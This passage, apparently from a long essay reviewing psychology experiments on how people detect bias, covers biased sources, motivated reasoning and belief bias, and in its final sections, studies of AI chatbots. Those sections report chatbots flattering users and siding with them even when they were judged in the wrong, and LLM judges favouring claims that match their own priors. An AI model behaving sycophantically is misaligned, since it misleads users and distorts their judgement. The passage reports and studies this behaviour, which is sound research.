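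Introspection can be accurate. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* describes five studies in which people chose between options with several features and then reported how they had decided. The researchers used computer models to infer from the choices which process each person had followed. Many people described their own process very accurately, and more accurately than informed observers did. But someone may know that they put price before size and still not notice that a seller's accent affected how honest the price seemed.

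### One's own biases under another name

If people judge themselves gently because they can look inward, they should judge their own decisions more harshly when they think someone else made them. Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge tested this prediction in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the first, participants said how likely they were to rent each of several Airbnb listings. Each listing had a star rating and a host's name chosen to sound distinctively African American or white.

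Participants then read that a host's race can bias such ratings, and judged from 1 to 7 how likely it was that race had biased a particular set of ratings. Some saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but believed they came from an algorithm or another person, and others saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices. People saw more bias in ratings they thought came from an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias when they thought the ratings came from another person. Later experiments found similar results for age, gender and attractiveness.

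Embarrassment could explain some of this, since few people want to tell a researcher that they are racist. The team therefore offered participants a cash bonus if their verdict matched that of someone else who had seen the same decisions, as Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. The difference remained. But participants detected the influence of factors people don't mind admitting to, such as a listing's star rating, equally well in their own decisions and an algorithm's. So self-protection probably contributes, along with introspection.

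These results are relevant to shared bias because an algorithm trained on a person's choices will tend to have that person's biases. Participants would have learned little by comparing its ratings with their own opinions, but the researchers had told them which bias to look for and shown them many ratings. They could therefore check the ratings against Kelly's standard of symmetry, under which a host's race should not matter. A person who reads one recommendation at a time, with no hint about what might be wrong with it, cannot make this check.

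Labeling the ratings as an algorithm's changed people's verdicts but not the ratings themselves, so the label probably just made people more inclined to see bias, at the risk of more false alarms. The extra suspicion did some good in the final experiment, where participants could revise the ratings they had just assessed. They made more corrections to the supposed algorithm's ratings, which ended up less biased than the ones they knew to be their own.

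### Inferring bias from disagreement

People who don't have a list of decisions to examine often judge a source's bias by whether they agree with it. Disagreement can be a legitimate clue, as the previous section explained. Experiments show how readily people use disagreement this way and its consequences.

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, found that people see those who disagree with them as biased. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes one study in which participants considered the views of a university president. The more they disagreed with the president, the more biased they thought the president was. People also chose more aggressive ways of dealing with opponents they saw as biased. Statistically, perceived bias accounted for part of the link between disagreeing with someone and favoring an aggressive response.

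A correlation of this kind does not show which came first, because someone who already wants a fight may call the opponent biased to justify it. Kennedy and Pronin therefore prompted some participants to see an adversary as biased. Those participants responded more aggressively, so the perception of bias was a cause of aggression. The researchers also found that people who respond aggressively appear more biased in turn, and less deserving of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin call the result a "bias-perception conflict spiral", in which each side gets new evidence of the other's bias, some of it produced by its own accusations.

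The manipulation shows the effects of believing that someone is biased, but not whether that belief was correct. The aggression would presumably have been the same either way.

News reports make a useful test because people on opposite sides can judge the same report. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps by a Lebanese militia allied with Israel. On a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7. Each side also feared that the programmes would turn neutral viewers against it. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

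The two groups disagreed about what they had watched, as well as applying different standards of fairness to it. The pro-Arab students thought that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while the pro-Israeli students thought 16% and 57%. At least one group must have been badly wrong, and a careful count of the references could have shown which. But judging whether the coverage was fair requires knowing what a fair report of the massacre would have contained, which was partly what the students disagreed about. Neutral viewers' ratings cannot settle this either, because those viewers may have had biases of their own. Their average was 3.8, between the averages of the other two groups but on the anti-Israeli side of the midpoint.

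Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) followed supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump through the televised debates of the 2016 election. Both camps thought, to a similar degree, that their own side based its views on proper considerations and that the other side was more influenced by bias. The researchers call this belief the objectivity illusion. People who showed it most strongly at the start later judged the debates more one-sidedly, and their attitudes became more polarised, even after the researchers accounted for how partisan they had been at the start. This order of events suggests that the illusion contributes to polarisation, but the study did not randomly assign people to have it, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

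In a second study, two days before the election, participants read blog posts supporting one candidate or the other, and rated the author who supported their own side as more objective. So the effect extends to a single unfamiliar writer, and readers would have been less likely to see bias in a blogger who shared their slant.

### Correcting for a known bias

A customer who knows that a dealer exaggerates can still learn from the dealer's price by adjusting it down. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (1979), Birnbaum and Stegner studied how people make this kind of adjustment. They asked students to value hypothetical used cars. For each car, the students saw one or two pieces of information, such as its blue book value (a standard price based on model, age and mileage) and an estimate from someone who had inspected it. The inspector might know little about cars or be an expert mechanic,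 and was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or independent. The researchers told the students that a friend of the seller might be too optimistic about the car and that a friend of the buyer might dwell on its faults.

The students' answers fitted a weighted average in which the judge corrects the source's estimate *before* averaging it with the other information. Leaving out a small term for the judge's initial impression, and giving the blue book value a weight of 1, the formula is:

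judged value = (book value + w × (source's estimate + correction)) / (1 + w)

Here w is the source's weight, which depends mostly on expertise. Suppose the book value is $500, a friend of the seller says $700, and the judge applies a correction of −$100.

| Weight of source | Without the correction | With the correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (500 + 700) / 2 = 600 | (500 + 600) / 2 = 550 | −50 |
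| 3 | (500 + 3 × 700) / 4 = 650 | (500 + 3 × 600) / 4 = 575 | −75 |

The correction to the estimate is the same in both rows, but it changes the final answer more when the source is an expert, because the expert's estimate makes up more of the average. Birnbaum and Stegner found that the friendship mattered more for experts in all five experiments, which ruled out two simpler theories. If people averaged everything first and adjusted for bias afterwards, the adjustment would be the same size regardless of the source's expertise. If they treated the friendship as a separate piece of information, it would matter less when the source was an expert, because the expert's estimate would make up more of the average.

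The students also gave biased experts less weight. When judging a fair price, they gave an independent expert a weight of 4.33 and an equally expert friend of the seller a weight of 2.77. So they responded sensibly to a biased source, both shifting its estimate in the right direction and relying on it less.

In the fifth experiment, 60 students judged each car three times, once to advise the buyer, once to advise the seller and once to set a fair price. The table shows the corrections, in dollars, that best fitted their answers.

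| Judge's role | Estimate from buyer's friend | Estimate from independent source | Estimate from seller's friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the buyer | +9 | +6 | −34 |
| Neutral | +20 | 0 | −35 |
| Adviser to the seller | +24 | +1 | −15 |

Students advising the buyer took $34 off an estimate from the seller's friend but added only $9 to one from the buyer's friend. When the same students advised the seller, they took only $15 off the estimate from the seller's friend and added $24 to the one from the buyer's friend. Birnbaum and Stegner comment that judges act as if a source on their own side is less biased. The students had no money at stake and had taken on the roles only for the experiment. The pattern was also weaker in the four earlier experiments, where each student played a single role, so the result calls for some caution. But it suggests that people can correct less for a bias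 when they share the source's interest, even after someone has pointed the bias out.

Since none of the cars existed, nobody can say whether $35 was the right amount to take off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins whose value they knew. One participant saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to estimate how much money was in it. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the estimators learned about the conflict of interest of advisers who gained from high estimates.

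Estimators who were told about their adviser's conflict of interest earned less than those who were not. Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, suggesting about $24 on average, compared with about $20 without disclosure. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their average estimate was about $18, compared with about $17 without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gave advisers a reason to exaggerate, to make up for the discount they expected, and also made them feel freer to do it because the estimator had been warned.

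The estimators knew the sign of the correction in the formula but not its size, and the disclosure had changed the size. People who see a "Sponsored" label on AI advice might likewise know which way to correct but not by how much. A source whose advice did not change in response to disclosure would be easier to correct for, if people had a chance to learn how large its bias was.

### Bias without dishonesty

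Unlike the coin advisers, who knew that they were exaggerating, many biased sources believe what they say, and people can recognise this. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, asked participants to imagine that they belonged to a group of aid organisations fighting an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A speaker urged the group to send its resources to one region instead of another. Some participants learned that he was attached to the region he favoured, but also that he was honest and knowledgeable. They rated him as both biased and trustworthy, and found him less credible because they saw him as biased.

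In *Influences of Source Bias That Differ From Source Untrustworthiness* (2020), the same three researchers studied what happens when a source changes position. People expect a biased source to keep taking the same side, whereas a dishonest one might say anything. A change of mind is therefore more surprising from a biased source, and it can be more persuasive, because listeners suppose that only strong new evidence could have caused it. Birnbaum and Stegner's model has a similar implication. In their example, a scientist employed by a nuclear power company says that reactors are unsafe. Listeners who correct for the scientist's presumed bias should move further towards that conclusion than if an independent scientist had said it.

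This is a fairly sophisticated way of treating bias, and it works well as long as listeners know which way the source leans. If they are wrong, they will correct in the wrong direction. For example, a reader who thinks a fair newspaper favours the government will take its criticism of the government too seriously and its praise not seriously enough.

### Are the accusations correct?

A few researchers have compared the bias that people expect in others with the bias those others show. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples to divide up responsibility for household matters, some good and some bad, and to predict how their spouse would divide it. People expected their spouse to claim too much credit for the good things and too little blame for the bad. In fact, spouses tended to claim more than their share of responsibility for both. Their bias favoured the things they remembered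 doing rather than what made them look good. People had therefore predicted the direction of their spouse's bias correctly for the good things but wrongly for the bad.

Miller and Ratner (1998) found that people also overestimate the influence of self-interest. They asked students whether they would give blood, either for a small payment or for nothing, and what they thought other students would do. The payment affected the students' own willingness much less than they expected it to affect other people's. A person who reasons from a source's interests, one of Goldman's clues for novices, may therefore exaggerate the bias that those interests produce. The coin estimators also knew about an incentive, but they underestimated its effect.

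Comparisons like these set average expectations against average behaviour, so they can show that people suspect too much or too little bias overall, but not whether anyone can pick out the biased sources. Testing that would require giving each judge an unlabelled mixture of biased and fair sources. The used-car experiments mixed the two, but the students read on every trial whose friend the source was. In the news and election studies the sources were unlabelled, but there was no agreed answer about which were fair.

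## Experiments on accepting welcome claims and rejecting unwelcome ones

Experiments on how people evaluate arguments can come closer to showing whether people's suspicions of bias are correct, because arguments are easier to grade than people. A logician can check whether an argument is valid, and a researcher can attach the same kind of evidence to a conclusion that one reader likes and another dislikes.

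Many of these experiments find that people demand less evidence for claims they welcome than for claims they don't. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this double standard by saying that people ask "Can I believe this?" when they would like a claim to be true, and "Must I believe this?" when they would rather it were false. Almost any supporting evidence will satisfy the first question, while a single flaw may be enough to answer no to the second. Suppose a man who drinks six cups of coffee a day reads that coffee protects the heart, according to a study of 40 people. He may accept the result without considering the size of the study, but if it had found that coffee damages the heart, he might have objected that 40 people is too few. Psychologists call this extra resistance to unwelcome claims motivated scepticism.

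The man might only be demanding more evidence, in which case he will reject more studies, both good and bad. Or he might be reading more carefully, which should make him better at telling good studies from bad ones.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The classic experiment on biased assimilation is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

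Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce an updated version of one of the studies. That study compares ten pairs of neighbouring states and finds that in eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given a different result. The study's supposed researchers reply that they tried another ten pairs and found the same pattern in seven. States differ in many ways besides their laws, so a reader who wants to find fault with this study can easily do so.

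The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters' average rating | Opponents' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Both groups preferred the study they agreed with, although the opponents weren't impressed by either. The same pattern appeared in their ratings of how convincing the studies were.

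The students also reported how their opinions had changed. After reading only a short statement of a study's result, both groups said they had moved towards that result. Once they had read the details, the criticisms and the replies, supporters said they had moved further in favour of the death penalty whichever study they had just read, and opponents said they had moved further against it. Perhaps they found something to object to in the details. By the end, supporters reported a total shift of 1.5 points in favour and opponents a shift of 1.7 points against. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarisation.

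The ratings have replicated well. In 2014, Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than the other one (3.1 in the original), and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher (1.8 in the original). Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues.

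The polarisation finding has not replicated as well. Guess and Coppock's participants also *said* that they had become more extreme, but people may be poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, so several researchers have instead measured opinions before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarisation as "real but infrequent", which could be compatible with no overall effect if a few people become more extreme while most do not.

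Guess and Coppock think the original design had a more basic problem, which is that all 48 students read one study on each side, so no comparison group had read something else. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how many of the two studies found a deterrent effect and how many found the opposite. Among people with moderate opinions, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found the opposite lowered that belief by about the same amount. Conservatives, who favoured the death penalty more than liberals did, lowered their belief in deterrence by half a point for each study against it.

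So people can call an unwelcome study shoddy and still be influenced by it. The ratings are good evidence that readers judge studies by their conclusions, but much weaker evidence that they ignore the studies they rate poorly.

### Doubting a surprising result

It may also be reasonable to give a surprising study a lower grade. A chemist who reads that pure water boiled at 60 degrees at sea level should suspect the thermometer. The calculation with the confident and doubtful judges showed the same for sources. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

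This objection explains the death penalty ratings fairly well. A student who had good reasons to believe in deterrence also had good reasons to suspect a hidden flaw in a study that found no deterrent effect. The objection also fits Guess and Coppock's finding that people moved towards the evidence, because people should still give a surprising study some weight. It doesn't establish whether the students marked the unwelcome study down by the right amount, because that depends on how good their reasons were, which nobody measured.

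### Comfort and plausibility

The chemist may have no feelings about the temperature at which water boils. She doubts the result because she already believes something else, a defence that would not justify rejecting a result because it is unpleasant. Wanting a claim to be true (comfort) differs from already believing it (plausibility), but the two usually go together. The table shows how to separate them, using a woman who feels perfectly well and a man with alarming symptoms.

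| | The person already believes it | The person does not already believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants it to be true | The woman hears that she is healthy | The man hears that he is healthy |
| The person does not want it to be true | The man hears that he is ill | The woman hears that she is ill |

If everyone in an experiment expects the same news they want, the results can't show whether they accept a claim because it is welcome or because they already find it plausible. The death penalty experiment has this problem, because the participants who supported the death penalty believed it deters crime and presumably also hoped to read that they were right.

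Ditto and Lopez (1992) studied the effect of wanting a conclusion, in an experiment described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

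All participants therefore saw the same result, which was good news for some and bad news for others. Those who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. This design is cleaner than that of the death penalty experiment because participants looked at identical evidence and had no earlier political commitment to defend. It also measures what people did, whereas Lord and colleagues relied on self-reports.

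But most of the participants probably felt healthy, like the woman in the table. If she thinks green means healthy, she expects the strip to change, so it makes sense to wait another minute when it doesn't. If she thinks green means ill, she expects no change and has no reason to keep watching. She could therefore behave exactly as the participants did without preferring either result. To show that preference affects how long people wait, researchers would need to test people like the man, who hopes for good news but expects bad. If he also waits longer when a blank strip means illness, expectation can't be the reason.

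Psychologists have argued for decades about whether findings of this kind can be explained without motives. Kunda (1990) discusses this criticism in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She thinks there is considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. For example, the coffee drinker can persuade himself that a study of 40 people is good enough, but he probably can't persuade himself that coffee prevents all disease.

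If people lower their standards for claims they want to be true, a source can mislead them with flattery, but if they lower them for claims they already believe, a source can mislead them by repeating a common mistake, even an unpleasant one. For example, a hypochondriac might accept a false diagnosis without question because it is what he always feared.

### Logic against belief

The plausibility of a conclusion should make no difference when someone judges whether an argument is valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if a premise is also false. So the chemist's defence does not apply when the only question is whether the conclusion follows.

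Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments like the following, which I have put in simpler words.

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

> No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The argument that some cigarettes are not addictive is valid, because if nothing addictive is cheap, then the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. But few people believe its conclusion. The argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, although everybody knows its conclusion is true. Its premises would also hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and the conclusion would then be false.

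Evans and colleagues gave students arguments of this kind, most of them hidden in short passages about topics such as police dogs and foreign aid. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often they said yes, averaged over the 120 participants in three experiments.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
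|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Psychologists call this effect of believability belief bias. It was strongest for invalid arguments, which students accepted 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% of the time when it was unbelievable. Students were also better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. They then accepted 46 percentage points more of the valid arguments than of the invalid ones, compared with 18 points more when the conclusion was believable.

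A person who shares a source's bias is in much the same position as the students reading believable conclusions. The source's conclusions look right to them, so they will often accept bad arguments for those conclusions. A conclusion seems to have this effect just by being plausible, even if it offers no comfort, since hardly anyone has a stake in whether all police dogs are highly trained.

The students may have had a sensible habit that didn't suit the task. Outside a laboratory, someone who follows an argument to an absurd conclusion can reject a premise such as "no addictive things are cheap", which is false. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* treats reasoning as inference from uncertain beliefs, and reports that people's inferences were mostly more coherent than chance whether or not the premises were believable. But Evans and colleagues had told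 their students to take the premises as true. In the third experiment, they told the students twice to answer yes if and only if the conclusion followed, and the students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations for why logic matters more when the conclusion is unbelievable. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe the conclusion. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow *necessarily*. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes. A student who is unsure what to do in such a case may fall back on what she believes.

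Selective scrutiny can't fully explain these results, because students rejected 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which careful checking should have led them to accept. *Necessity, possibility and belief* compared unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones and found a marked tendency to reject the unbelievable ones, whatever the logic of the argument. So people seem to need more convincing to accept conclusions they don't believe, in addition to any closer reading they do.

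In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers. When the argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises correctly accepted the argument, compared with 5 of the 23 who did not. Considering both premises may have helped, but some students may have cited them to justify an answer they had already chosen. The pattern was also weaker in the third experiment, where everyone thought aloud while working.

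In the third experiment, each of 32 students judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Sixteen accepted one particular argument, and 9 of them also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected that argument, 8 accepted the other. Students who put logic above belief on one argument were hardly more likely than the rest to do so on the other, so the students did not divide into logical and illogical ones.

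### People who reject their own arguments

If people judge arguments carelessly when they agree with the conclusion, they should judge their own arguments carelessly too. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again, were reminded of their answer, and were shown another participant's answer and explanation. They could then change their own answer.

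On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and told the participant that he or she had given a different answer. Participants who had been wrong were told they had given the right answer, and those who had been right were told they had given the most common wrong answer.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the remaining 108 participants, 60 (56%) rejected an explanation they had written a few minutes earlier. In 42 of those 60 cases, the explanation supported a wrong answer. In a second experiment, 50 of 86 participants (58%) rejected their own explanation, and 34 of those 50 explanations supported wrong answers.

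Bad explanations were more common than good ones to begin with, so it is more informative to compare the rates of rejection.

| | Rejected own explanation for a wrong answer | Rejected own explanation for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42 of 64 (66%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Second experiment | 34 of 49 (69%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

The participants were therefore more critical of the bad explanations, which suggests that scrutinising an opponent's argument can improve people's judgement. In the first experiment, 44 of the 108 participants had the right answer before the switch and 68 had it afterwards. Some of that improvement came from the design, because the researchers credited everyone who had been wrong with the right answer, so those participants only had to stick to it to be right. If participants had rejected the same number of explanations at random, about 55 would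 have ended up with the right answer. So roughly half of the improvement came from telling good explanations from bad ones.

The second experiment also shows that people rarely notice what is wrong with an answer while writing an argument for it. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then had to write an argument for it and could change the answer if they wished. On the problem that the researchers would later switch, only 23 changed their answer and 141 kept it. Those who were wrong were not noticeably more likely to change than those who were right (17% against 13%). It is therefore unlikely that people improved later simply because they had seen the problem before.

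People may have turned down so many of the explanations because they reasonably put some trust in answers they thought they had worked out themselves, but that doesn't explain why they turned down more of the bad ones.

The results may apply mainly to weaker reasoners, because people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that a sceptic could conclude that some of those who missed it weren't paying much attention. But the researchers counted anyone who claimed to have noticed the switch as having noticed it, and in the first experiment only 32% of those people could say which problem had changed. On most of the problems without a switch, both groups were more likely to reject arguments for wrong answers.

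The switch made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with it. Researchers could separate these two effects by showing people a stranger's argument for an answer they believe they gave themselves. The results on belief bias suggest that disagreement matters more, because all of those arguments came from someone else and the students still accepted most of the invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. If so, people will scrutinise a source only when they disagree with it, even if it is separate from them.

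### Everyday political arguments

It is less clear that disagreement makes people better at judging arguments outside the laboratory, most of which are not syllogisms. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US. They then had the participants rate the quality of one 75-word argument for or against each claim. Some arguments gave good evidence, some included a point that undermined their own conclusion, and some relied on the endorsement of an authority such as Joe Biden, then president.

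On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones and 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority. Their own beliefs made a bigger difference, with ratings of the same kind of argument differing by about 1.95 points between people at opposite ends of the belief scale. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 112 people, with a difference of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality.

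The figure for belief compares the most extreme opinions that participants could express, while the figure for quality depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. If they had included a few paragraphs of gibberish, quality would presumably have had the larger effect, so the results don't show that belief generally matters more than quality.

More importantly, participants in both studies marked down unwelcome arguments by about the same amount whether the arguments were good or bad. This is what one would expect if people demanded more of unwelcome arguments without reading them any more carefully. With logic problems, by contrast, people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they disagreed with the conclusion. Perhaps careful reading helps less with political arguments because a weak one may still have some merit, whereas a single flaw is enough to reject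 a syllogism.

The result may also depend on the statistical method. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) also reduced the ratings to two categories and analyzed them using signal detection theory. They report that in this analysis, belief did affect how well people told good arguments from bad. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did better the stronger their beliefs were. The researchers suggest that the two methods may give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how the variables are related.

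The objection about surprising studies applies here too, because an informed reader may know of other evidence for a conclusion. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues accept that letting prior beliefs influence a rating isn't necessarily irrational. They wondered whether a welcome argument reminds readers of things they already know, which the readers then credit to the argument. If so, readers should later falsely remember welcome statements as part of the argument. A surprise memory test gave this little support, because beliefs did not affect memory in the same way for all the arguments. The studies also can't separate the effect of finding a conclusion comforting from the effect of finding it plausible, because people generally want their political opinions to be true.

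Using a language model to judge arguments may only replace the reader's prior beliefs with the model's. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues tested models that rate how persuasive a text is. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, the models scored a bare assertion higher than a well-made argument against it if the assertion matched the beliefs they had acquired in training.

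## Experiments on what makes people trust or suspect an AI

If people examine unwelcome claims more closely than welcome ones, a chatbot that agrees with its users should attract little suspicion. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Some recent experiments vary how much a chatbot agrees and measure how much people trust it. Others keep the AI the same and vary what people hear about it.

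### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, people who took a clear position approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

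Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that much of the human advice came from Reddit, where users tend to be argumentative. Politer people might have approved more often. But when they had ordinary participants give advice in a live chat, the human advisers still affirmed what the other person wanted to do much less often than an AI adviser did (47% of conversations versus 87%).

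Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which they had told to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified and reasonable or unjustified and unreasonable. Participants who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point further "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

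This doesn't quite show that people prefer a biased chatbot to a fair one. Nobody checked who had been right in these conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot was also biased, because it condemned everyone. Participants may have rated it lower because it blamed them unfairly. The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and they report that people often took neutral answers as approval.

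Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used a better standard, the verdict of the Reddit forum. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum, without knowing that its members had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the forum. They again rated the approving reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. The forum's verdict is only majority opinion, but the reply that participants rated lower was at least the one most outsiders would have given.

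Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that such remarks were about equally common for the flattering chatbot and the disapproving one. By this measure, flattery did not change how objective the chatbot seemed. The measure is weak because it relies on open-ended comments, and participants who didn't mention objectivity may still have had a view on it.

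### Noticing agreement without calling it bias

Rathje and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured how biased people considered chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 participants. They instructed some chatbots to validate participants' political opinions and others to question them. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

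A validating chatbot would tell both a supporter and an opponent of gun control that they were right. It could not be accurate with both, but each would see only their own conversation. Each would also share the bias the chatbot showed them, so neither would have much reason to suspect it. Unlike a newspaper, whose slant matches that of only some readers, a sycophantic chatbot can match the slant of every user.

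In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) describes the third experiment, which tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated the participant or disagreed. Opinions became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A user who is on guard against compliments could therefore miss the one-sided facts that change their opinion.

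People notice flattery when researchers ask about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Participants noticed the uncritical agreement most, and the extra excitement in the chatbot's tone much less.

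But people may not regard agreement as a fault. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another participant. They rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than the human advisers, meaning that it agreed with their initial plan and reassured them about it, but also as much more trustworthy. Within each group, the more sycophantic an adviser seemed, the less manipulative people thought it was (a correlation of about −0.4).

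A correlation doesn't show that agreement made the advisers look honest. The AI also wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and gave more facts, which could explain much of the trust. But people had plainly noticed the agreement, and it had not put them off.

Because agreeing with a good plan is not a sign of bias, Maier and colleagues tested whether the AI was accommodating its users by putting the decision to the same model directly, 20 times as a participant or adviser. It gave the whole £97 to charity every time. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Participants could see that the AI agreed with them, but they could not see that it gave a different answer when there was no user to agree with. The advice did not reliably change how much people finally gave.

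### Do people want more agreement?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one model. The baseline had no special instructions, and the live experiment on personal conflicts had lacked a chatbot like this. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement. Of the other two, one was mildly sycophantic and the other strongly so. The table shows how three of the versions did on standard tests before anyone used them.

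| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept challenging its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Two hundred participants then discussed questions such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They did not rate either sycophantic version above the baseline. Giving in to almost any pressure therefore gave a chatbot no obvious advantage, although each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a small preference.

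This is compatible with the results of Cheng and Rathje, who compared chatbots that agreed with users to chatbots that objected. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting more agreement than an ordinary chatbot already gives.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked what kind of agreement with an adviser matters. An adviser can recommend what a person wants to do but give reasons the person rejects, or recommend the opposite but give reasons the person shares. The researchers surveyed 121 people in the US and UK about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person.

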